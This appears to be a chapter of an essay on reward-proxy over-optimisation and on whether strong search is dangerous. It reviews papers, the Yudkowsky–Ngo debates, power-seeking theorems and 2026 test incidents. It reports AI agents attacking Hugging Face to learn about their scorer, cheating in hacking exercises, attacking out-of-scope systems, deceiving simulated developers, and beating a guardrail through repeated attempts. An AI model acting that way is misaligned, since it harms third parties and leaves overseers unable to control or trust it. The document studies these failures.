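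Neither paper gave a simple rule for how the peak moves when developers collect more preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. From candidate sets of different sizes, up to all 8,192, they selected the answer the proxy scored highest, and they recorded the highest average gold score across set sizes.

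They also proved a ceiling on the gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. At first K is the smaller term, so more optimisation raises the ceiling. Once K passes the other term, only more data can raise it. Picking the best of n candidates gives a K of roughly log n − 1, so it is worth comparing very roughly pM candidates. With a hundred times more than that, the proxy would have to make distinctions that its training data can't support.

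The experiments matched the predicted dependence on data. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, almost as much, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows this exact form. In the simplified formula, 500 times more comparisons raise the ceiling by only about 40%. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

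However, a ceiling on quality doesn't imply that quality will fall with further optimisation. In the part of the proof that shows the ceiling can nearly be reached, the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the data. Optimising such a proxy harder eventually stops raising expected quality in the model, but never lowers it. When quality falls after the peak, it is probably because the trained proxy overestimates some of the options it scores highest, and better estimation could turn part of the fall into a plateau.

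These experiments also used quite weak search. Choosing among 8,192 answers is 13 bits of selection, and the results don't show what happens at 30 bits. Aouad and colleagues left human preferences and training the answering model itself to future work.

### When a penalty fails

In reinforcement learning, developers usually keep the trained model close to the original by subtracting a penalty from the score, proportional to the KL divergence between the two models. Whether this works depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed, especially how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

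Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, so that the original model produces an answer overrated by more than t points with probability 1/t². It gives an answer overrated by more than a million points once in a trillion tries. Now let a new policy copy the original model 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give one of these overrated answers. Its average score rises by at least about 1,000 points, while its KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.001 × log(10¹²), or about 0.03. The penalty would have to exceed 36,000 points per unit of divergence to cancel the gain, and a policy that gave answers with even larger errors would still gain more than that penalty took away.

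The same trick is impractical when errors are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of one point, an error of a million points has a probability of about e^(−5 × 10¹¹), and making one answer in a thousand contain such an error would require about 500 million units of divergence. The penalty grows with the logarithm of an answer's rarity, and under a normal distribution that logarithm grows much faster than the error.

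Kwa and others (2024) proved the general result. When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can score arbitrarily high while diverging arbitrarily little from the original model and being no more useful. A penalty for divergence therefore fails when enormous scoring errors are rare but still too common for the penalty to offset. In the example, 999 answers in 1,000 are exactly as good as before and the rest get their high scores from error, so the average score is very high even though the answers are no better.

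A quantilizer would have prevented this. The new policy made the overrated answers a billion times more likely, but the KL divergence stayed small because it is an average and these answers are still only one in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 can't make any answer more than 1,000 times more likely. *When to use quantilization* similarly argues that agents that maximise a score minus a penalty tend to settle on one fixed action, and that the hidden loss from this action could be arbitrarily large.

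Developers can also remove a heavy tail by capping the score. A commenter under the same post suggested this, comparing it to pass/fail grading. The proxy then no longer distinguishes among outputs at the cap, some of which may have got there by cheating. The good fit that Aouad and colleagues report doesn't show how often real proxies have heavy tails, because their theory assumes that true quality is normally distributed, and a sample of 8,192 answers per prompt would be unlikely to contain the kind of error that matters here.

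### Does a fall in quality point to catastrophe?

One view is that over-optimising a proxy makes results worse but not dangerous. The experiments in which quality fell tested chatbot answers, and the worst result was a bad answer with a high score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective, are benign, and that developers can typically fix the objective afterwards.

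An average is also the wrong statistic for rare disasters. Aouad and colleagues evaluated about a million answers (128 × 8,192). If one answer in a billion were catastrophic, their sample would most likely have contained none, and the quality curve would have looked the same. Whether the curve rises or falls therefore doesn't show how near catastrophes are.

The other answer is that the fall is an early, mild form of a failure that becomes catastrophic when the optimiser is strong and can act on the world. Marklund and colleagues prove this under certain conditions. They compare a capable agent, which has a fixed objective that scores outcomes, with two baselines. One is a policy that knows nothing about the world or what people want, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The other is a highly competent agent with an arbitrary goal, which might change the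 world beyond recognition. They call a result catastrophic when it is worse than a threshold set between the two baselines.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. It is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a large blackout. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted.

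For the agent to stay above the threshold, its objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what people want:

information needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as acceptable results become rarer among arbitrary goals. Designers have to list many acceptable outcomes because most will turn out to be unattainable. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

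The conclusion depends heavily on these guesses. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale whose maximum is 1, arbitrary goals lead to about 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or at least 4 million yes-or-no comparisons. A large company could collect that many. The requirement becomes impractical only if p is far smaller or acceptable outcomes are extremely rare among those the agent could reach. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement may still be enormous. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

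The theorem covers agents that pursue a fixed objective while they act. Developers usually train a system on an objective and then freeze it, and Marklund and colleagues say that such a system isn't explicitly optimising a fixed objective during use. It is an open question whether it behaves as though it were. They also suggest that agents that keep learning what people want might avoid the problem.

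The experiments support one premise of the catastrophe argument, that a proxy can diverge from the goal behind it when it is optimised hard. How much harm this causes depends mostly on what the outputs can do, and the quality curves don't measure that.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that some optimisation can be worthwhile, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers supply, optimising some proxy by a limited amount makes the agent do better than an uninformed policy, as long as the uninformed policies aren't all equally good in practice. The proof doesn't establish what that amount is. Gao and colleagues could see where quality peaked because they graded the answers with a gold model. Developers who have only the proxy would see its score keep rising past that peak.

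## Is strong search dangerous whatever it is used for?

A bad chatbot answer usually does little damage, but Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that if a task is so hard that no person could find a plan for it, anything that does find one is dangerous. He said this is true whether the finder is a mind, a program without goals or a device that doesn't think at all.

Yudkowsky made the argument in replies to Ngo, who kept suggesting systems that could think well without pursuing anything in the world. When they published their conversation, Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any part of it his "main" idea, because he adapted what he said to each person's doubts.

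### The argument from plans

Put together, his replies run roughly as follows:

1. A plan is a path through time that starts with actions and ends in an outcome.
2. To find a good plan is to find, among all possible actions, some whose outcome scores high on a chosen measure.
3. Which actions lead to which outcomes is a fact about the world. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is true whether or not any machine has paperclips as its goal.
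4. A strong enough search for paperclips will therefore arrive at such actions, however it works inside.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates this with an imaginary "outcome pump", a time machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. The pump has no mind or model of the world. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks it to get her far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear.

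The pump leaves the ordinary chances as they are and discards every history without the outcome:

P(history given the outcome) = P(history) / P(outcome), for any history that contains the outcome

Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that firefighters would carry her out and a 10 in 1,000 chance of the explosion. If nothing else could move her, the outcome had a probability of 11 in 1,000, and the pump would produce the explosion ten times out of eleven.

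The same formula also limits the harm, much as the bound for quantilizers does, because the pump can multiply the probability of a catastrophe by at most 1 / P(outcome). So the pump supports a weaker claim than step 4. When people ask for a very unlikely outcome, they can no longer assume that events will take a normal course, but how much harm follows depends on what share of the histories that reach the outcome are harmful.

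Yudkowsky's paperclip version is worse, because it picks whatever leads to the most paperclips, not just any history with enough of them. He granted that no AI could match a time machine, which could do the equivalent of buying winning lottery tickets. He used the comparison because people tend to imagine superintelligent machines overlooking obvious strategies. He said that if a person can see a way to get a certain number of paperclips, they should expect a strong optimiser to get at least that many.

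Yudkowsky used "search" to mean more than a program that lists candidates and compares them. Ngo pointed out that a poet may plan only a few words ahead and still write a highly polished poem. Yudkowsky said that it may be hard to find the part of a cat's brain that searches for ways to catch mice, but evolution and the cat's own failures have tuned many parts of the brain, which together produce movements that catch the mouse from many starting positions. A neural network might produce strong plans in the same way, and someone who inspected it might not find any search.

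The argument is about outcomes in the world, and Yudkowsky made exceptions for other work. He thought developers might get a machine-readable proof of one theorem mildly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, from a system that combined a vast memory for shallow patterns with a deep search. He said an AI that only analysed data it had played no part in producing would be more dangerous than that, but maybe less dangerous than one that designed experiments, because designing an experiment already means searching for actions with particular effects. So even on his account some strong searches could be fairly safe, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only those.

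### Planning for a world that isn't there

Ngo proposed a planner that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan. Its users describe a hypothetical situation. The plan would work in that situation, but the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in the real world. In his later summary, Ngo said that such a system reasons about consequences without using that reasoning to choose its own actions.

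Yudkowsky agreed that this was a coherent thing to build and that it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that training would reliably produce it, since a system trained on hypothetical cases might acquire goals that extend beyond them. He also thought that a text that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imagined world might do the same in this one. And if someone fed the planner a description of the actual world, it would become the dangerous kind without any internal change. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that the two systems can be very similar, though Ngo maintained that they can also be quite different.

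That last point shows that the planner's safety depends on its users. The planner might harm no one if they kept to hypothetical cases, but they would want plans they could use in the real world. A design for a molecular machine that works in an imagined laboratory with ordinary chemistry also works in a real one, so a hypothetical case offers less protection the more useful it is.

### Plans for people to read

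A simpler proposal was to have the system write down its plans and let people carry them out. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system would use to choose which plans to show people. He added that if an AI designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email.

Ngo asked why a planner couldn't produce plans the way the visual cortex recognises objects, without choosing its outputs for the sake of some result. He guessed Yudkowsky would say that developers have to train the planner by rating its plans, and so would get plans that earn good ratings instead of good plans. Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty remained even if they got exactly what they asked for, because the output would still be a path to a high-scoring outcome. He called a planner whose output wasn't such a path "nonwet water".

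Ngo asked how the system decides what to tell people, but Yudkowsky answered by describing what the plan does once someone follows it. A harmless plan to cure a disease is also a path to a high-scoring outcome, so knowing that a plan steers towards an outcome isn't enough to tell whether that outcome is the wrong one.

Ngo also suggested that the system should output only a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky answered with a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which is high-level and safe. He thought the danger depended on how hard the plan was to find. He argued that people could already carry out any plan they could have thought of themselves. To find one they couldn't, the system would have to model a great many details of the world and work out a plan that fits them, and a small error in its aim could be fatal.

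Shah and Yudkowsky discussed written plans again in November 2021. Shah said that such a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to realise where it leads. Taking away a system's ability to act therefore raises the capability level at which it becomes dangerous, and he thought there was a real chance that measures like this would raise that level above the one needed for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky thought this would not help significantly if the plans were powerful enough to save the world. He described megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no human could check.

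Ngo asked whether training could produce a system only somewhat beyond human ability that spends 99% of its time on the task and 1% on how to manipulate the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designed nanosystems and spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators would be lethal. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never completed the thought. A fixed percentage becomes less reassuring as systems think more. If a design takes the equivalent of 1,000 years of an engineer's thought, 1% is ten years.

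Ngo later suggested that a better measure was how much extra reward the system would get in training from starting to model people, compared with getting better at engineering. If modelling people brings no extra reward, training shouldn't favour it directly. Yudkowsky answered that abilities can also arise as by-products. His example was nuclear engineering, which humans can do even though evolution selected them for making handaxes and outwitting rivals.

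### What the search is aimed at

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time and moderated the conversation, tried to restate the argument without referring to minds. He imagined a written plan for founding a company, one that succeeds almost every time anyone follows it. The plan would need instructions for whatever might go wrong, perhaps including superhumanly good methods for finding competitors' weak points and putting pressure on them. Such a plan is alarming wherever it came from. It must keep adjusting to stay on track towards its goal, and the ability to do that doesn't determine which goal it serves.

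Soares compared a strong plan to a laser that has to hit a distant target through fog and mirrors, and so needs ways to refocus and redirect its beam. People who try to switch the system off or change its goal are one more disturbance to overcome. Developers therefore need a plan that overcomes nearly every disturbance except the ones they cause themselves. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy. It explains why resistance to correction might come with competence, but it doesn't prove that the exception is impossible. Soares thought that people who understood minds well enough could design a system with this exception, but that it wouldn't arise by default.

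Shah and Yudkowsky then found that Shah had misread the claim that a plan is itself dangerous. He had taken it to mean that any workable plan for building nanosystems is dangerous whatever its source, which seemed to him obviously false if the source is well motivated. He now took it to mean that reading the plan adds no safety, because a superintelligence with bad aims would choose one that looked convincing. Soares agreed that having a powerful optimiser that only produced plans for a given goal and stayed open to correction would solve most of the problem. He thought the hard part was aiming the optimiser.

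Strong search is dangerous when its aim is wrong and the options it considers include harmful actions. To conclude that it is dangerous in practice, one also has to argue that developers will probably give it the wrong aim.

Yudkowsky's example was a scaled-up MuZero, the game-playing system. He said it would remove people because they were in its way, the same reason it stamps on a Goomba, an enemy in *Super Mario Bros.* Shah agreed, provided the system was pursuing a misaligned goal, and asked what that goal would be and how training had produced it. Yudkowsky guessed that it would be something whose pursuit had coincided fairly well with high scores in training. He said it would be hard to be more specific, just as nobody could have predicted human desires from the fact that evolution selects for passing on genes.

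Shah also asked why human scientists don't try to take over the world to do the best possible science. Yudkowsky replied that people pursue science for the sake of other goals, which gives them a natural reason not to sacrifice those goals to science. Shah took this as support for his view that the final goal matters, and that a system may search hard for good predictions without having prediction as its final goal. Yudkowsky accepted that possibility but was not reassured, because the system might have some unrelated final goal, or might start with dozens of fragments of desire that later combined into a goal nobody had intended.

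### Degrees of trying

Shah also objected, in his comments on debate, that an AI in a debate might try to win without trying so hard that it would take over the world to do so. People are very capable without trying that hard, and he did not think it was crazy that AI systems could be too.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered with a scale of possible responses to an opponent's slogan in an argument about gun control. At the bottom, the speaker gets angry by reflex. Higher up, the speaker looks for a reply that will work, and at the top, the speaker looks for anything that would win, including taking over the world. Bensinger thought the levels above reflex differ in how many kinds of strategy the speaker considers and how efficiently the speaker finds the best one. A stronger search is therefore higher on the same scale, not a different kind of activity.

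Shah accepted the scale but said it didn't change his point. He described a future in which developers simply scale up their systems and train them by debate, and the systems happen to stay near the mild end until they can set up stable regulation of AI or do better alignment research than any person. He said that in this story humanity takes a huge, unjustified risk and survives anyway. He put the chance of disaster within it at perhaps 30% or 50%, but said his figure was unstable. He claimed only that he knew of nothing that ruled the story out.

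Another commenter replied that people already try to do those things with mild search and can't, so a system that could would have to search harder. Shah agreed that one person with human-level reasoning isn't enough. But he thought a system could improve mainly through better heuristics, which find good plans more quickly without considering a wider range of plans.

Measuring search strength in bits doesn't distinguish between searching a range of options better and widening that range, though the difference matters for safety. An engineer with better judgement finds a better design among possible bridges, while one who thinks of bribing the inspector has widened the range. Shah's hope is therefore most plausible where the outputs are things like bridges or circuits. Where the outputs are messages to people, the range already includes manipulation, and a search could find it through better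 heuristics alone.

The two sides also disagreed about how the change would come. Shah expected heuristics to become gradually less shallow. Soares expected a shift at which plans become coherent enough to do frightening things, and thought systems that hadn't reached it would neither destroy the world nor save it. If Shah is right, developers should see mild versions of the problem first and have time to learn from them.

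### The best case for tools

Karnofsky's 2012 proposal for tool AI leaves a person to act on the output, as Google Maps does when it shows a route. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, developed a fuller proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that a large collection of AI services could provide everything people want from general AI. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so AI research could speed up without any single system that has long-term goals.

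Drexler responded to the fear of strong search by arguing that strong optimisation can constrain a system. A translation service that spent part of its computation on schemes for world domination would be slower or more expensive than one that only translated. If developers optimise hard for good, cheap translations, that optimisation should remove the scheming along with other waste.

This is a good reply to the assumption that more optimisation always means more ambition, but it works only if scheming doesn't improve the score. A system that designs circuits and is graded in a simulator gains nothing from understanding its users, unless it can tamper with the simulator, whereas a service graded by customer satisfaction may gain a great deal. Someone also has to divide large tasks into bounded ones, which may be the hardest part of a task that nobody understands.

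Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes one way a software tool could go wrong. A user specifies what counts as a solution, and the software searches for something that meets the specification. A powerful search may find a solution that meets it in a way the user never intended, and the harm comes when somebody uses that solution.

The search itself could also cause trouble before it produces an answer. Sophisticated software may plan how to search, including which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources, and rate each plan by how likely it is to produce a solution in time. A highly rated plan might begin by acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt the work. A tool that carried out this plan would have become an agent. Karnofsky's safeguard doesn't cover this case, since his user reviews the answer and not the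 steps that produced it.

A chess program can't do this, because its options don't include actions outside its own calculation. An AI research assistant's options do include such actions if it can run code, buy computing time and search the internet. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that programs that choose their own data and computations learn and perform better than programs that can't, which is a reason to expect more systems like the assistant.

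The most ambitious recent version of the tool proposal leaves out the search for plans. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and has no goals. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If several theories fit the data, the answer should weight each by its plausibility, so that the system doesn't become confident in one too early.

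Bengio and colleagues say that such a system should become more accurate and safer with more computation. The question and the data determine a correct probability, and more computation brings the network's estimate closer to it. An ordinary reward maximiser can instead use more computation to find new ways to exploit errors in its reward. They suggest using the Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail. Before an AI agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability was too high.

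If it works, this is an exception to the rule that more computation brings more danger, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computation. With any finite amount, the estimates contain errors, and an agent that searches for plans the guardrail will approve is also searching for those errors. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 100,000, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that submits 1,000 harmful plans gets at least one through about 1% of the time, while an agent that submits a million almost certainly succeeds. The guardrail is then a proxy like any other, and its developers would have to limit how many attempts an agent gets. If the malign-prior argument is sound, even the limit of unlimited computation may not be safe.

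Users could also turn the predictor into a planner. If they ask which plan an engineer probably followed, given that the project succeeded, a perfect predictor uses the same formula as the outcome pump. It takes the plans engineers might have written and weights each by its chance of success. If such projects succeed one time in ten, the answer will look much like an ordinary good plan. But if they almost never succeed, conditioning on success rules out nearly every ordinary plan, and the answer could be almost anything that works. The predictor has no goal in either case, but the search becomes stronger as the success that users ask about becomes rarer.

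### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Arguments about power often rely on examples, so Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to prove a general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They studied an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. They defined the power of a state as the average reward an optimal agent could go on to collect from there, where the average runs over many possible reward functions:

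power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, and V(s) is the total reward from s onwards under the best policy for that reward function. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards.

Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off, which leaves it in one state for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in A, B or C. Let each state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. The "off" state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward it finds there. The "on" state has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three such numbers.

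Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on "off" in 6 of them and on A, B or C in the other 18, so an agent patient enough to care only about its final state will stay on in three cases out of four. With 1,000 final states reachable by staying on, it would stay on in 1,000 cases out of 1,001. The theorems generalise this counting argument to any environment with the right symmetries, where one choice gives the agent a copy of every option the other choice offers, plus additional options.

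The first theorems covered only optimal policies. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to many decision-makers that are not optimal, including some that choose partly at random. The extended result requires only that changing the decision-maker's target can redirect its choices in the right way. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the internal details of the search matter less than people expect.

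But the theorems count reward functions, and developers don't choose theirs at random. In the small example, a developer who gives the highest reward to "off" gets an agent that switches itself off, which is consistent with the theorem. "Power" here also means having options, which is very different from controlling people. Turner himself later objected when others cited the theorems as evidence about trained neural networks. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that even agents with randomly chosen desires show only some of the tendencies on Bostrom's list. They favour keeping their desires and having more choices later, but he found no general bias towards acquiring resources.

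Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) tried to connect the theorems to training. They assumed that a trained agent's goal is chosen at random from the goals consistent with the rewards it received, and they proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. The result depends heavily on that assumption. Goals that fit the training rewards equally well can differ greatly in how easily a given network learns them, and if the easily learned ones mostly permit shutdown, the result no longer follows.

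## What have strong optimisers done so far?

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, and it soon beat the best existing programs, which were already stronger than any person. It has only ever searched for winning moves. AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts the shape into which a protein folds, and the correct answer is a far smaller fraction of the possibilities than in chess. A chain of 100 amino acids has 99 links. If each link has two angles with three possible settings each, the chain has 3¹⁹⁸ possible shapes, or about 3 × 10⁹⁴. Picking the right one takes about 314 bits of search strength, yet AlphaFold has only ever predicted shapes.

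In a 2021 debate, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether people could already build systems that outperform humans at quite a few tasks without a search general enough even to try to take over the world. Yudkowsky said they undoubtedly could. He said one difference between a chess player and something that could colonise galaxies is generality, which comes from being able to learn new domains. AlphaZero outputs game moves and AlphaFold outputs positions of atoms, and understanding people would not improve either system's performance in training.

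Yudkowsky said it had been clear to him in 2008 that a superintelligence would be able to solve protein folding, but that he could not have predicted that a system well below human general intelligence, AlphaFold, would do so by 2021. This is a small point in Ngo's favour, because a safe system solved a famous problem that had seemed to need a dangerous one. The harder cases are general models, which can write code, use the internet and read about their own tests.

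### From never to always

General language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The clearest result on long tasks came in December 2026 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. It told each model to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave no further guidance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

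AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. It had not seen models do this in its earlier simulated networks. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No defenders responded, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

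A system can go from almost never completing a task to almost always completing it without a jump in its underlying ability. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 discussions, suggested in a comment on Ngo's written summary of his views that reducing the error rate per step could have very superlinear effects on long chains of reasoning in programming, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.99% it finishes 90% of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, which makes the curve gentler. But if a danger level is defined by a task, developers could still see one model fail at the task every time and its successor succeed almost every time.

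In this test the models did what AISI had asked them to do. Other agents in 2026 did things that nobody had asked for.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a security benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

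*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, read the agents' messages, and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

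The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken through the specified flaw, so many agents had unintentionally been given an impossible task. The agents soon worked out what the flags must be, but they had inferred from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems held information about the scorer. The investigators had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to these labels, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 66 more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

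OpenAI had never set up the transcript check, so the agents could have got full marks without the attack by handing in the flags they had already worked out. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that we should not expect a superintelligence to miss any strategy that people can see. These agents missed the easiest strategy because they believed something false about their scorer, but they still did serious damage.

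The incident fits the argument from plans quite well. A search for a passing score may find an honest solution if the task has one. If there is none, every plan that earns a passing score is a cheat, and a more persistent search only finds more ambitious cheats. The agents needed only a score, an impossible task and enough time, not a lasting wish for power. Some of them had budgets that let them run for days.

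It also offers some support for instrumental convergence, since agents with many different tasks all found that wider access and more information would help. But they showed little of the drive to keep running that Omohundro predicted. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. One that thought it could no longer pass wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that can't score loses nothing by stopping, so its choice is consistent with the theory, but the theory doesn't explain why it would care about the others' scores. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may be why.

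Many agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined it anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, mentions an agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

It is much less clear how common such behaviour is among strong agents. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those that OpenAI launched, and nobody has published how many of the rest had impossible tasks or never found the board. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent and did not intend to release. The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running with its cyber safeguards off. OpenAI withheld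 details of how it trained the research model. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They warn that it often adopted the attackers' point of view, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception by a model whose other copies had joined the attack.

In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last one people get. A commenter suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do so. Both readings can be true, but the commenter's is more worrying if trying hard at a bounded task is enough to produce this behaviour, because developers train agents to try hard.

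### Testing the setting and the model

Most of the known cases come from tests in which people told a model to attack something and switched off the safeguards that would normally stop it. In one set of tests, AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers, which are software filters that block harmful requests. The instructions did name the simulated networks the agents could attack, as OpenAI pointed out, and listed several systems as out of bounds.

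The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents started attacking real targets, given the open internet connection and the missing safeguards. He is right that the setting made the behaviour possible and perhaps likely, but it can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found no such action in 112 of the 122 runs. It would be useful to know whether stronger models do it more often in the same setting.

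AISI has two sets of figures that bear on this. In ordinary hacking exercises, it measured how often models tried to reach the flag by shortcuts or by actions that the rules prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
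| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14%). Chance could move that figure by about three percentage points in either direction, so if the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences between the three OpenAI results could be due to chance. These results are not evidence that cheating rises with capability.

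In September 2026, however, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, meaning the shared code on which other programs depend, more often than earlier OpenAI models. In simulations with the cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also deceived simulated developers with false identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Complete attacks became occasional but did not stop, so unclear instructions were at most part of the cause.

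GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the three models, was also the only one that ever asked for permission. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably no person had written the reply. A model that asks has at least recognised that there is a boundary, and this gives developers a chance to stop it, presumably by making the automated reply a refusal.

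GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at almost the same rate in the first test, but their rates of completed supply-chain attacks in the second were zero and 6.3%, possibly because the first test counts attempts and the second counts successes. Suppose two models are equally willing to break the rules, and each begins an unsanctioned attack in 30% of runs. If one finishes a fifth of its attacks and the other nearly all of them, their results will be about 6% and 29%, close to the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out a range of lesser unsanctioned activities at a higher rate, which suggests that willingness probably rose too, but the published percentages don't separate willingness from the ability to finish an attack.

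A fixed setting doesn't isolate capability either, because successive models differ in training as well as capability. The models may also have noticed that the environment was a simulation and acted differently because of it, which AISI called the main limitation of its results. The flat cheating rates include only the cheating that testers detected, and AISI says more capable models could find cheats that nobody foresaw or put more effort into hiding them. OpenAI similarly warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

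The evidence that stronger models break rules more often is mixed and comes from a few models. There is better evidence that they do more harm when they break rules, since completing a long attack takes skill.

### When cheating spreads

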